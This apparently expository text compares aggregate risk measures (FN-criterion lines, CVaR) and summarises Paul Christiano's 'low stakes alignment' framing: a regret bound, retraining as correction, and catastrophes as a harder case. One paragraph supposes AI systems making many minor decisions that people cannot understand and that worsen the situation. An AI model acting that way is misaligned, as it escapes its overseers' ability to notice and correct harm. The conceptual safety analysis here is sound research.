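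Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, demonstrate the inconsistency with two systems. One has 0.1 accidents per year with ten deaths each, and the other has 0.01 per year with 100 deaths each. Each uses 100% of its allowance under the line 1/n, which limits how often accidents with n or more deaths may happen per year. If a regulator judges the systems together and doubles the allowance to 2/n, they use 55% of it. If both systems were 1.8 times as dangerous, each would fail separately, but together they would pass, using 99% of the doubled allowance. Expected deaths avoid this inconsistency because the two systems' averages add up.

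CVaR can fail this test too. Because it is subadditive, two systems exactly at their separate limits can have a combined CVaR below the sum of those limits. In finance this is considered a virtue because it reflects the benefit of diversification. Evans and Verlander would presumably see it as a defect, since combining two reports does not save anyone.

### Low stakes and single catastrophic decisions

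Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes a setting in which average performance is enough. His post *low stakes alignment* calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of a system's decisions. They care only about its average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If conditions change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the total harm becomes large.

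The formal goal is to keep the total harm over T decisions, compared with a system that always acts as people want, within an amount of order

ρ · k · √T,

where ρ is the most that one decision can matter and k is the number of decisions between collecting data and using the retrained model. Suppose ρ is 1, k is 1,000 and T is 100 million. Ignoring constant factors, the bound allows an average harm of 0.1 per decision, and this falls as T grows. If a single decision can cost 10,000, the same bound allows an average of 1,000 per decision, which is hardly any protection. Christiano derives the bound for convex losses and gives informal reasons to expect something similar for neural networks.

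Low stakes do not guarantee safety. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that every large change takes thousands of small steps. If people can't understand what AI systems are doing, many decisions that each seem minor could still make the situation worse.

Christiano treats catastrophes as a separate part of the problem that is harder to formulate. When one decision can do irreversible harm, retraining comes too late. This alone doesn't justify risk aversion, because the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms apply to a single decision as well as to a million. But it means that, under either objective, a developer has to estimate the probability and cost of the catastrophe from something other than the system's record.
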